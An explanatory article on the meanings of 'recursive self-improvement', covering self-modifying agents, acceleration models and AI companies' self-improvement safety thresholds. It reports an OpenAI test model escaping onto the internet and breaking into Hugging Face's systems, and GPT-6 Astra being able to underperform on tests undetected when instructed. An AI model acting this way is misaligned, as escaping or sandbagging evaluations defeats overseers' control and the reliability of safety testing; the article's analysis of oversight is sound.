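Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, argues that most of these uses depart from what Yudkowsky meant in 2008, which was a running AI rewriting its own algorithm. For example, the AI might notice that its working memory was too small for research and enlarge it directly. Lermen says current systems have no special insight into how they work, so an AI that does AI research would mostly select data, tune settings and improve training environments, as human researchers do.

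Lermen thinks the difference affects both speed and safety. Direct self-modification would have short feedback loops and would very likely lead to extremely rapid progress, while automated research would be slower and might improve a system other than the one doing the research. An AI that understood how its own preferences were encoded might be able to preserve them, but an automated researcher would lack that understanding, and each generation could drift further from the original goals. Lermen still expects people to lose control eventually in either case.

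The distinction between the two mechanisms is useful, but the historical argument is weaker. Good wrote about machines that design other machines. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that designs an improved version of itself, which does not require editing a running program. Yudkowsky's definition of a seed AI also lists self-understanding separately from recursive self-improvement, which suggests that recursive self-improvement did not already include it.

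### Repeated training and self-modifying agents

Deng and colleagues' formula for self-improvement extends naturally to several rounds of training:

*m*<sub>*k*+1</sub> = *I*(*m*<sub>*k*</sub>, *D*<sub>*k*</sub>)

Each round trains the latest model, *m*<sub>*k*</sub>, on data it helped collect, *D*<sub>*k*</sub>. People choose the training operation, *I*, which stays the same in every round, but a better model can still make the next round more effective by supplying better data or judgements. Chen and colleagues therefore call Self-Rewarding Language Models, in which the model judges its own responses, the first widely noted training loop that was "genuinely recursive".

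Other systems leave the model's weights unchanged and rewrite the agent scaffold. They are often named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead of proofs. An agent built on a fixed language model rewrites its own code, and the system tests each new version on programming benchmarks and keeps an archive of versions that later rewrites can start from. The 2025 paper reports that the agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

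A more recent system, AIDE², rewrites an agent that does machine-learning research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its two loops. In the inner loop, the research agent edits code to raise a score until it has used up a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent reads the research agent's own code and past results, then proposes a rewrite. AIDE² accepts the rewrite only if the new agent's solutions score higher than the best earlier version's on data hidden from the research agent.

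In eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites, and the software accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. Two further runs produced two and four accepted rewrites. Picking the best of 99 noisy results tends to exaggerate the gain, so benchmarks not used for selection are better evidence. On four such benchmarks, the final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent. One of the four involved a physics-based weather model, unlike any of the tasks used for selection.

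These results show that software can repeatedly improve a research agent, but they are weaker evidence of recursion. In the main run, the human-engineered agent proposed all the rewrites using Claude Opus 4.7, while the agents being revised used the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. Each accepted version became the code to be edited in the next step, but it did not do the editing. Srikanth and colleagues also tried one of the discovered agents as the editor. It produced further accepted rewrites, but the results were too noisy, and more runs too expensive, to tell whether it was a better editor than the human-engineered agent, as strict recursion would require.

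### AI research and the design of a successor

An AI system can also contribute to AI development without editing itself. AlphaEvolve, a Google system, proposes programs and keeps those that score well on an automatic test. Chen and colleagues consider it the clearest existing case of AI output feeding back into AI development, because it found faster code for matrix multiplication and better ways to schedule work in data centres. The gains spread beyond AlphaEvolve to Google's other systems.

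Another system, A-Evolve-Training, managed the later training stages of a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks without human intervention. It proposed changes to the data and training method, launched the runs and decided what to keep. The resulting model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87, and placed eighth out of roughly 4,000. Partway through, the system detected that its internal test scores were reaching new highs but its external results were not improving. It then began to treat a high internal score as a reason to reject a candidate. People still set the objective and the range of options the system could search.

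Anthropic reports a similar division of labour in a study of whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. A group of Claude agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers, in 800 cumulative hours and at a computing cost of about $18,000. Two human researchers had closed roughly 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

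To design its successor alone, an AI would also have to decide which problems are worth working on. The evidence that models can do this is mixed. Favaro and Clark describe 129 moments at which a researcher at Anthropic had taken an unproductive direction. The company's best model made its own suggestion for each one, and another copy of Claude acted as judge, knowing how each session ended. The judge preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 64% of cases. This sample favours the model because it includes only choices that turned out badly. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

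### Self-evolution

"Self-evolution" overlaps with several of these processes. Chen and colleagues use "deployment-time self-evolution" for anything a system improves while it is in use, including a single answer, weights updated for one session, and its scaffold. *DeepSeek-R1* used "self-evolution" for reinforcement learning before the model's release. The term therefore doesn't specify what changed or when, or imply that one improvement helps produce the next.

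In work on agents, "self-improvement" often refers to changes that build up in prompts, memory and "skills", which are written procedures with code that an agent loads when it needs them. Adding more skills does not necessarily make an agent better. On the benchmark SkillsBench, skills written by people raised the pass rate by 16.2 percentage points, while skills written by language models produced no measurable gain. Several newer methods try to close this gap by testing and revising the skills.

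### Bounded and open-ended improvement

Chen and colleagues mainly distinguish between bounded self-refinement and open-ended recursive self-improvement. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system also changes the criteria or the mechanism of improvement, and nothing external stays fixed.

Suppose an agent rewrites itself to pass more of 100 programming tests. It can never pass more than 100, and anyone can compare two versions by running the same tests. If the agent can also replace the tests, that limit no longer applies, but comparing versions becomes harder because a higher score could mean that the agent is better or that the new tests are easier.

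By this standard, AIDE² and the Darwin Gödel Machine are bounded, since neither can change the benchmarks used to select its rewrites. Self-Rewarding Language Models is harder to classify, because every round of training also changes the judge. The Red Queen Gödel Machine is closer to the open-ended case, because it changes agents and their evaluators together, on the premise that a fixed test will not stay valid as the agents improve.

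The distinction is separate from autonomy, for which Chen and colleagues use another scale. That scale runs from a person reviewing every change, through a person auditing an automatic process, to no human review. An AI that designed its successors alone but had to pass fixed tests written by people would be bounded and would still meet Favaro and Clark's definition.

"Open-ended" also does not mean that improvement will continue forever. In the Mirror Loop study, models from three providers criticised their own work for ten rounds with no outside information. The amount of new information in their revisions fell by 55%, and the models mostly restated what they had already written. A single verification step in the third round restored progress. Chen and colleagues conclude that fully closed loops tend to degrade. They add that no practical system has to be fully closed, and that nobody knows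 how little outside information is enough.

### Any feedback, faster growth or full autonomy

Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, described three definitions of recursive self-improvement in a short note. Some people use the term for any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. Others require the feedback to be strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, and still others require fully autonomous growth. The table shows how the definitions apply to four hypothetical cases.

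| Case | Any feedback | Faster than exponential | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People use AI to write code for the next model, and progress is steady | Yes | No | No |
| People and AI work together, and each doubling of capability is quicker than the last | Yes | Yes | No |
| An AI designs its successors alone, but each doubling takes longer | Yes | No | Yes |
| An AI designs its successors alone, and each doubling is quicker | Yes | Yes | Yes |

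According to the METR note, Karpathy, Patel, Musk and the online forum LessWrong define recursive self-improvement as "any feedback", Lambert defines it as faster-than-exponential growth, and Favaro and Clark define it as full autonomy. The note quotes none of them, and its attributions vary in accuracy.

In an interview summarised in TeamDay's *Elon Musk*, Musk said that each model is largely built by the one before it, although the process is not yet fully automated. Longport reports a similar remark, that recursive self-improvement has been happening for some time while people still supervise. The LessWrong wiki, as quoted by Lermen, defines the term as "making improvements on one's own ability of making self-improvements". This definition requires no particular speed or autonomy, but it does not cover every way a model can contribute to AI development. For example, a model that writes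 a faster data-loading program helps its developers without becoming better at improving itself.

Nathan Lambert's essay *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026) sets three conditions: models must be able to keep improving themselves, each model must bring bigger improvements than the last, and friction must not slow the process. The note reads this as super-exponential growth, which is reasonable because Lambert writes that each version improves more efficiently and that the loop leads to an intelligence explosion. However, he never uses the term "super-exponential", and bigger improvements each time are compatible with ordinary exponential growth, in which 100 grows by 10 and then 110 grows by 11. His third condition even describes the growth that friction would spoil as an "exponential". The note also leaves out the requirement that models sustain the loop themselves.

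The attribution to Favaro and Clark is mostly accurate, although their definition concerns what an AI can do and does not mention growth. They write "We are not there yet" and describe three possible futures: the trend stalls, AI makes companies ever more efficient while people set the direction, or AI systems build their own successors. They think the evidence points towards the second.

In the same month, Clark (2026) also used a looser definition. *Import AI 460* distinguishes a "maximalist" version of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI can autonomously design its successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies rises at a compounding rate. Clark gives the maximalist version a 60% chance of happening by the end of 2028 and thinks the prosaic version has already started at Anthropic. The two texts therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether recursive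 self-improvement has begun, using much the same data.

Those data include an eightfold rise in the amount of code that Anthropic's engineers add to its products and systems. Favaro and Clark say this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The gain also may not compound, since a useful tool can speed up work once and then have no further effect. The rise did become steeper as newer models took on longer tasks, which gives the prosaic claim some support. Clark calls the evidence suggestive but not conclusive.

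Whitfill, Cunningham and their co-authors do not use "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. They ask instead whether there is a *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers, the computing power for training and other outside inputs stopped growing. They note that almost any technology involves feedback.

### When each doubling is faster than the last

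A simple calculation shows why the strength of the feedback matters. Suppose some measure of capability takes 12 months to double, and each later doubling takes *q* times as long as the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings, in months, is:

*T*(*n*) = 12 × (1 + *q* + *q*² + … + *q*<sup>*n*−1</sup>)

| Number of doublings | *q* = 0.8 | *q* = 1.0 | *q* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
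| 5 | 40 months | 60 months | 89 months |
| 10 | 54 months | 120 months | 312 months |
| 20 | 59 months | 240 months | 2,240 months |

With *q* = 1.0, growth is exponential. With *q* = 1.2, capability keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last, and 20 doublings take about 187 years. With *q* = 0.8, the total time never exceeds 12/(1 − 0.8) = 60 months, however many doublings there are. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth like this, in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time. No physical system can do that, so the formula must fail before month 60. A forecast then depends on how many doublings happen before the formula fails.

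Their own model explains where a number like *q* could come from. It follows algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which rises when developers need less computing power to reach the same capability. In its simplest form, with outside inputs held fixed:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*<sup>*e*</sup>

The left side is the pace of improvement. The exponent *e* is the total strength of the feedback, so when *A* rises by 1%, the pace rises by about *e*%. If *e* stays constant, each doubling of *A* takes 2<sup>1−*e*</sup> times as long as the last. A *q* of 0.8 corresponds to an *e* of about 1.32, and a *q* of 1.2 corresponds to an *e* of about 0.74. Acceleration is self-sustaining when *e* is greater than 1.

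The exponent has two parts. Past discoveries directly make new ones easier or harder to find, and they also produce more capable AI, which speeds up research. Take some invented numbers. The direct part is 0.4, a 1% gain in efficiency makes AI 0.5% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up research by 0.8%. Then:

*e* = 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8

AI is helping to improve AI in this example, but each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before. If AI sped up research twice as much, *e* would be 1.2 and each doubling would take about 13% less time than the one before. Both cases count as recursive self-improvement if any feedback is enough, but only the second does if growth must be faster than exponential.

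Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate for current systems using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point gain on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual productivity gain per point at about 9% since coding agents appeared, and think it has been increasing. The METR note calls the calibration "very loose", so the estimate does not firmly place current systems below the threshold.

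*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses a similar condition as a "reproduction number", like the one used for epidemics. When the number is above 1, the effect of an improvement grows from one development cycle to the next, and when it is below 1, the effect fades. The number can pass 1 before acceleration is visible. Progress can also be rapid while the number is below 1, if something other than the feedback is driving that progress.

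Forecasts depend heavily on how much research AI is assumed to do. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which growth became infinite within six years, assuming that AI had fully automated software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The 9% estimate is consistent with this result because it describes AI that still works alongside people.

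### What the doubling example leaves out

The calculation treats *q* as a constant, but bottlenecks could raise it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduced the computing power needed for that process to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Progress could therefore speed up for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Shortages of data, of computing power for experiments or of human judgement could have the same effect.

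Lambert makes a similar argument about managing agents in Interconnects. A researcher can use three or four at once very effectively, but few people could find useful work for 30 or 40 every day. He expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential in retrospect. Anthropic has already met one such limit, because its engineers cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

Experiments and training runs also take time. With *q* = 0.8, the twentieth doubling would take about five days, which would be impossible if every doubling required a training run of several weeks.

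Outside inputs are also missing, and they can shorten doubling times without any feedback from AI. According to Anthropic, the length of the tasks that models can complete used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four. That looks like a *q* below 1, but it does not show that the acceleration would sustain itself, because companies were also buying more chips and hiring more researchers. Better AI may have led to some of that spending, since more capable models earn more money for chips. An extended version of the model by Cunningham and colleagues includes this economic feedback.

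Finally, it is unclear in the example which capability is doubling. AI might become much better at making algorithms efficient, where a computer can check the results, without improving as quickly at other work. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. Even a broader acceleration would not speed up everything else equally. Favaro and Clark point out that, even with greater intelligence, a drug's effects over decades of use can't be known until those decades have passed.

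## Self-improvement thresholds in AI companies' safety rules

Forecasters disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement, but a company that writes the term into its safety rules has to define it. Several AI companies have published rules that set capability thresholds for their models. When a model crosses one, the company is supposed to add safeguards or, in some cases, stop developing the model. A threshold that nobody can test gives little protection, because the company can always conclude that its model has not reached it.

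A dispute about cybersecurity in July 2026 shows how the wording of a threshold can allow two readings. A model that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Under OpenAI's rules, one way for a model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity is to develop working attacks "of all severity levels" on many well-protected systems without human help. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) that if this incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. The same article raised the possibility that a model would first have to demonstrate a more severe kind of attack, such as taking control of an operating system.

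### Three companies' definitions

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a category called AI Self-improvement, with two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if its help is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it is capable of recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research and development. One sufficient sign is a "superhuman" research-scientist agent. The other is a generation of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

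In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as release. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) calls this a rewrite. At the end of September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new practices. Its November assessment of GPT-6.2 still used the existing High and Critical levels.

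Anthropic's rules have changed more. In March 2025 it divided its threshold for AI research into two, according to a change note quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering. The lower one, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic who works remotely. The higher one, AI R&D-5, was the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling combines growth in computing power with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. Anthropic estimated that the leading models' effective computing power had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. The threshold was two years of such growth in one, or roughly:

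35 × 35 ≈ 1,000-fold in a year

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy matched safeguards to each capability level and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not meet them. Version 3.0 replaced that structure in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, is organised around recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for Anthropic's own safety work, and risk reports with external review. The two 2025 thresholds therefore no longer apply, but they remain useful for comparison because they distinguish replacing a researcher from speeding up research.

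Google DeepMind made a similar division in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. Its "acceleration" level applies when people have used a model to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. Its "automation" level applies when a model can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same total cost.

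| Threshold | What it measures | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help given to human researchers | No release until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risks; stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | Superhuman research ability, or speed | Safeguards during development too; a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate ones |
| Anthropic 2025, AI R&D-4 | Replacing one junior researcher | Stronger security and a written case about the risk of misaligned models |
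| Anthropic 2025, AI R&D-5 | Speed | Still stronger security |
| Google DeepMind 2025, acceleration | Speed | Stronger security and a review of the risks |
| Google DeepMind 2025, automation | Replacing a whole team at similar cost | Still stronger security and a review of the risks |

If a threshold is based on research speed, a company can measure it fairly objectively, but by the time it has several months of evidence, the acceleration has already happened. It also has to separate AI's contribution from that of extra chips. OpenAI calls its own speed criterion a "lagging" indicator. If a threshold is based on whether a model can replace a researcher, a company could test the model before relying on it, but would first have to decide what the researcher's job includes. For example, an entry-level researcher fixes bugs but also notices when an experiment is pointless.

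### One system, different verdicts

An AI system might write and repair research code extremely well but be unable to choose worthwhile experiments. With its help, a company might produce each new generation of models in four weeks instead of the 20 weeks that similar progress took in 2024, and keep up that pace for six months. Human researchers would still choose every experiment and interpret every result.

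| Threshold | Crossed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Almost certainly | The help is worth more than a good assistant's |
| OpenAI, Critical | Yes | Four weeks is one-fifth of 20, although the system is not a superhuman scientist |
| Anthropic 2025, AI R&D-4 | No | It cannot do a junior researcher's whole job |
| Anthropic 2025, AI R&D-5 | Uncertain | It depends on whether effective computing power grows about 1,000-fold in a year |
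| Google DeepMind 2025, acceleration | Yes | Progress is much faster than before |
| Google DeepMind 2025, automation | No | People still do part of the work |

OpenAI defines the Critical level as fully automated research, but a company could meet the speed criterion with people involved at every stage. *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists finding ways for people to stay "part of the self-improvement loop" as one of OpenAI's goals. As the speed criterion is worded, keeping people in the loop would not keep a system below Critical.

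Conversely, a system could cross AI R&D-4 without speeding up research. It might be able to do everything an entry-level researcher does, but cost so much to run that the company seldom used it.

### Where revision and self-training fit

The thresholds concern what a model can do for AI research, so neither revising an answer nor ordinary self-training meets any of these definitions. A model that corrects a restaurant bill has not contributed to AI research, and one that trains on its own majority answers may get better at mathematics but remain a poor research assistant. Self-training could still push a model over a threshold if it made the model good enough at research, but so could any other training method.

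In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI explains that its reasoning models learn during training to refine their thinking and recognise their mistakes. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna had the same types of training as GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI judged that neither reached the High threshold for self-improvement.

A model with fixed weights that only ever helps engineers build a different model can also cross a threshold.

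### What OpenAI measured

For GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, OpenAI used five tests of self-improvement ability:

- **Internal Research Debugging:** find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days.
- **KernelGen 1P:** write fast, correct low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware.
- **NanoGPT:** make a small language model reach a target score in less training time.
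- **PostTrainBench Lite:** improve a small open model within five hours, using one processor.
- **MLE-Bench Revised:** solve 72 problems of the kind set in machine-learning competitions.

Astra scored 78.05% on the debugging test, or 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI placed this below its "indicative threshold" for High. The company considers debugging a likely early sign of research ability, because bugs waste a lot of time and computing power, and fixing them involves searching through large amounts of information but doesn't require new infrastructure.

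The NanoGPT score is the percentage by which a model cuts the original training time. The best human solution scores 72.38%. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI cautions that success on a small model does not show that an AI could design and operate a training run at the largest scale.

PostTrainBench Lite comes closest to the everyday idea of an AI that trains an AI. The agent chooses the data and the training method, and its score depends on how much of the gap it closes between a model that has only been pre-trained and a version that professionals have tuned:

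score = (*S*<sub>trial</sub> − *S*<sub>base</sub>) / (*S*<sub>instruct</sub> − *S*<sub>base</sub>)

If the pre-trained model gets 30% on a test and the professional version gets 70%, an agent that reaches 50% scores 0.5. The formula limits scores to between 0 and 1, so an agent that beats the professional version scores the same as one that matches it. A judge model gives 0 to any agent that cheats by training on the test questions. Even a perfect score would show only that the agent could reproduce existing work on a small model, which is much easier than designing its own successor.

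All five tests measure skills that a research engineer needs. They are reasonable but indirect evidence about High, because High is defined by a model's effect on OpenAI's whole research staff. None measures the time between generations of models, so they have little bearing on the speed criterion for Critical.

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November 2026. As quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model it had released that met its High threshold for AI self-improvement, and that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not meet it. OpenAI uses High to mean that a model is a very good research assistant, and reserves Critical for recursive self-improvement.

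### Interns and agent-workdays

OpenAI also measures its progress towards automated research outside the framework. Three days after publishing the system card for GPT-6 Astra, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's newest released model was still below the High threshold at the time. This is consistent with the announcement, because an intern who needs direction contributes less than the capable mid-career engineer described in that threshold.

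The best-known figure in the announcement is that by mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time, so one agent that runs around the clock counts as three agent-workdays per day regardless of what it accomplishes. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, incorrectly reports the figure as more than three days of research output per human day.

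According to the same announcement, humans still intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, but the available computing power had also grown. OpenAI warns that bottlenecks will probably keep overall progress from matching these measures.

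The announcement uses "RSI" throughout without expanding the abbreviation, as Willison noticed. OpenAI writes that it does not yet know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI". The word "full" suggests that RSI comes in degrees, whereas under the framework a model either reaches Critical or does not.

### Who decides, and what happens next

The main criticism of OpenAI's threshold is that the company judges its own models. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5's abilities in biology and cybersecurity, but not in self-improvement. The system card for GPT-6 Astra likewise reports evaluations by SecureBio and Irregular in those two fields, while its self-improvement section describes only the five tests above. A company has an interest in the result because crossing a threshold can delay a release.

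The same critique objects that OpenAI does not define "superhuman research-scientist" or specify which safeguards would be good enough at Critical. The first objection seems right. Models already do some narrow research tasks better than people, so without a list of required abilities, nobody can tell how broad a superhuman system would have to be. The second matters less if OpenAI halts development until it has specified the safeguards, but halting depends on the company recognising that it has reached Critical.

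OpenAI has so far replied only in part. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce would work inside the company to assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Their announced remit does not include deciding whether a model has crossed the self-improvement threshold. OpenAI has also proposed that the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

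Outside testers would also have to consider that a capable model might deliberately do badly, because a low score is reassuring only if the model was trying. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on tests without being caught, it could do so. This doesn't show that Astra held back on the debugging test, and OpenAI found it better aligned overall than its predecessor.

Mowshowitz gives OpenAI credit for admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High, and notes that the company increased monitoring and checked the model's alignment. He doubts that these steps would be enough "if it mattered most".

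Some evidence of what restrictions do in practice comes from the cybersecurity threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity and required it to run in more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline. A rule that restricts one model may therefore slow work on that model without slowing the company's research much. This is a serious limitation for self-improvement, where the danger is the overall pace of progress.

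### Legal definitions

The law is little help in defining self-improvement. Recital 110 of the European Union's AI Act, part of its explanatory preamble, mentions the risk of models copying themselves or training other models but sets no threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which relates the company's practices to Californian and European law, has risk tiers for cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, but no separate tier for self-improvement. A system that improved itself beyond its developers' ability to supervise it would presumably come under loss of control, but one that merely made AI research five times faster might not.

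## How to tell which meaning a text uses

A company's safety rules usually define their terms somewhere. Many research papers do not, so readers have to infer the meaning from the method. Five questions usually settle it:

1. What changes? It could be one answer, the model's weights, the agent scaffold, the evaluator or a different AI system. A paper that reports a learning rate is changing weights. One that describes only prompts probably isn't.
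2. How long does the change last? A revised answer matters for one request, while new weights last until someone replaces or resets them.
3. Where does the feedback come from? Common sources are the model's own review, a vote among its samples, an answer key, an error message, a stronger model and a person.
4. Which parts does the model supply? The questions, answers, criticism, corrections and scores can all have different sources.
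5. Who checks the result? Something decides which answers or updates to keep, and a separate test usually measures the finished system.

A model's self-correction can be intrinsic in use even if its training was not. For example, developers may train a model with an answer key and then have it revise its answers without one.

Feedback and checking are easy to confuse. If the model rereads its $96 solution to the restaurant bill and notes that it left out the appetizer, the note is feedback. Comparing the revised total with the known answer, $108, is a check.

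### Two axes and what they leave out

Chen and colleagues classify methods along two axes. The first is what the system improves, and it has four categories:

| Category | What improves | Papers in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment-time self-evolution | Answers, weights or the scaffold while the system is in use | 393 |
| Training-time self-iteration | The weights, in a separate training phase | 340 |
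| Self-evaluation | The judges, verifiers and other evaluators | 318 |
| Auto research | AI research itself | 139 |

The other 60 papers concern theory, limits and safety.

The second axis is the amount of human oversight. It ranges from a human *in* the loop, who reviews each change, to a human *on* the loop, who audits an automatic process, to a closed loop with no human review. In nearly all the surveyed papers, a human is on the loop.

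The first axis covers what changes, and the second mostly covers who checks. The first axis only partly determines how long a change lasts, because the deployment-time category includes both revised answers that soon disappear and scaffold changes that accumulate. Neither axis covers where the feedback comes from or which parts the model supplies. For example, STaR and training on majority answers would both count as training-time self-iteration with automatic scoring, although only STaR needs an answer key. Chen and colleagues rank feedback separately, from formal verifiers as the strongest to a model's assessment of itself as the weakest.

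They also acknowledge that both axes take the objective as given, so a system that keeps raising its score on an outdated test looks the same as one that is becoming more useful. The five questions have the same gap, so a reader still has to ask whether the test measures anything worth improving.

The axes also don't show how a system changes over time. If one system improves its answers, then its evaluator, and then its research method, it appears in three unconnected places on the grid. Chen and colleagues cite a related problem called "scientific amnesia", in which a model keeps what it learned in successive training campaigns, but the process for running those campaigns doesn't improve with experience.

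### Training a model to revise: SCoRe

Several methods change a model's weights so that it revises answers better. They fit definitions of both self-training and self-correction, because the model learns the skill in training and uses it when it revises.

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) showed why training a model to correct itself is difficult in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. When they rewarded a model for a correct second attempt, both attempts improved but the difference between them did not grow. The model had learned to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged. A model fine-tuned on examples of corrections got better at correcting a fixed set of old mistakes but worse at correcting its own, which had changed during training.

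Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards correct second attempts while keeping the first attempts close to those of the original model, so that the two don't become identical. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

bonus = *α* × (*r*<sub>2</sub> − *r*<sub>1</sub>)

Here *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> are the rewards for the first and second attempts, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *α* sets the size of the bonus. If *α* is 2, the second attempt earns 3 for fixing a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one, 0 for staying wrong and −2 for replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

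Across both attempts, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3 points, while two right answers earn only 2. This scoring could therefore reward a model for answering wrongly at first and then correcting itself. First attempts became more accurate, so the model does not seem to have learned to do this.

The rewards come from an answer key, which the model is not given. During testing there are no rewards, and when asked to revise, the model is told only that there might be an error. The table shows the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 problems from MATH, as percentages of all 500.

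| Model | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| After SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Kumar and colleagues report a 15.6% improvement in self-correction. This figure compares the effect of revision before and after training. Revision lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points after. Of the 15.6-point difference, 14.4 points come from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers, so the training method, SCoRe, mainly taught the model to keep right answers unchanged.

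A version trained only on single attempts scored 61.8% on its first attempt, 2.6 points below SCoRe's final score, which requires a second response. A fairer comparison gave each method 32 solutions per problem. Voting over 32 independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while generating 16 solutions, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5. This is good evidence that revision gives the trained model something that more samples would not. Kumar and colleagues trained for only one round of revision, so further rounds may help less.

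### Who supplies the corrections

*Recursive Introspection* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes revising an answer over several attempts as a form of "self-improvement" at test time. Its method, RISE, fine-tunes a model to do this by pairing the model's own attempts at a problem with better responses. These come either from a stronger model or from the best of 16 new samples by the same model, as judged by the correct answer. Training gives more weight to the better responses.

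The paper's title could mislead a reader who knows the terms from elsewhere. "Recursive" refers to repeated revision rather than to a model designing its successor. "Introspection" means that the model reviews its earlier attempts, without any special access to its internal states.

After two rounds of training with corrections from a stronger model, Llama2-7B solved 37.3% of GSM8K problems on its first attempt. A vote over its answers from five successive attempts scored 55.0%, compared with 51.0% for a vote over five independent attempts. The 55.0% therefore reflects both revision and self-consistency.

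Voting did better when the model supplied its own corrections. Llama-3-8B rose from 65.6% to 73.8% over five successive attempts, but a vote over five independent answers scored 80.7%. Qu and colleagues ran only one round of training in this version and expect more rounds to help. For now, the evidence that RISE beats voting depends on help from a stronger model.

In *Teaching Language Models to Self-Improve through Interactive Demonstrations*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2023) also use "self-improve" to mean that a model gives feedback on its own output and uses it to revise that output, which Deng and colleagues would call self-refinement. They found that small models learn little from examples of large models correcting themselves, because the two make different mistakes. For example, a small model might miscopy a number where a large one gets a sign wrong.

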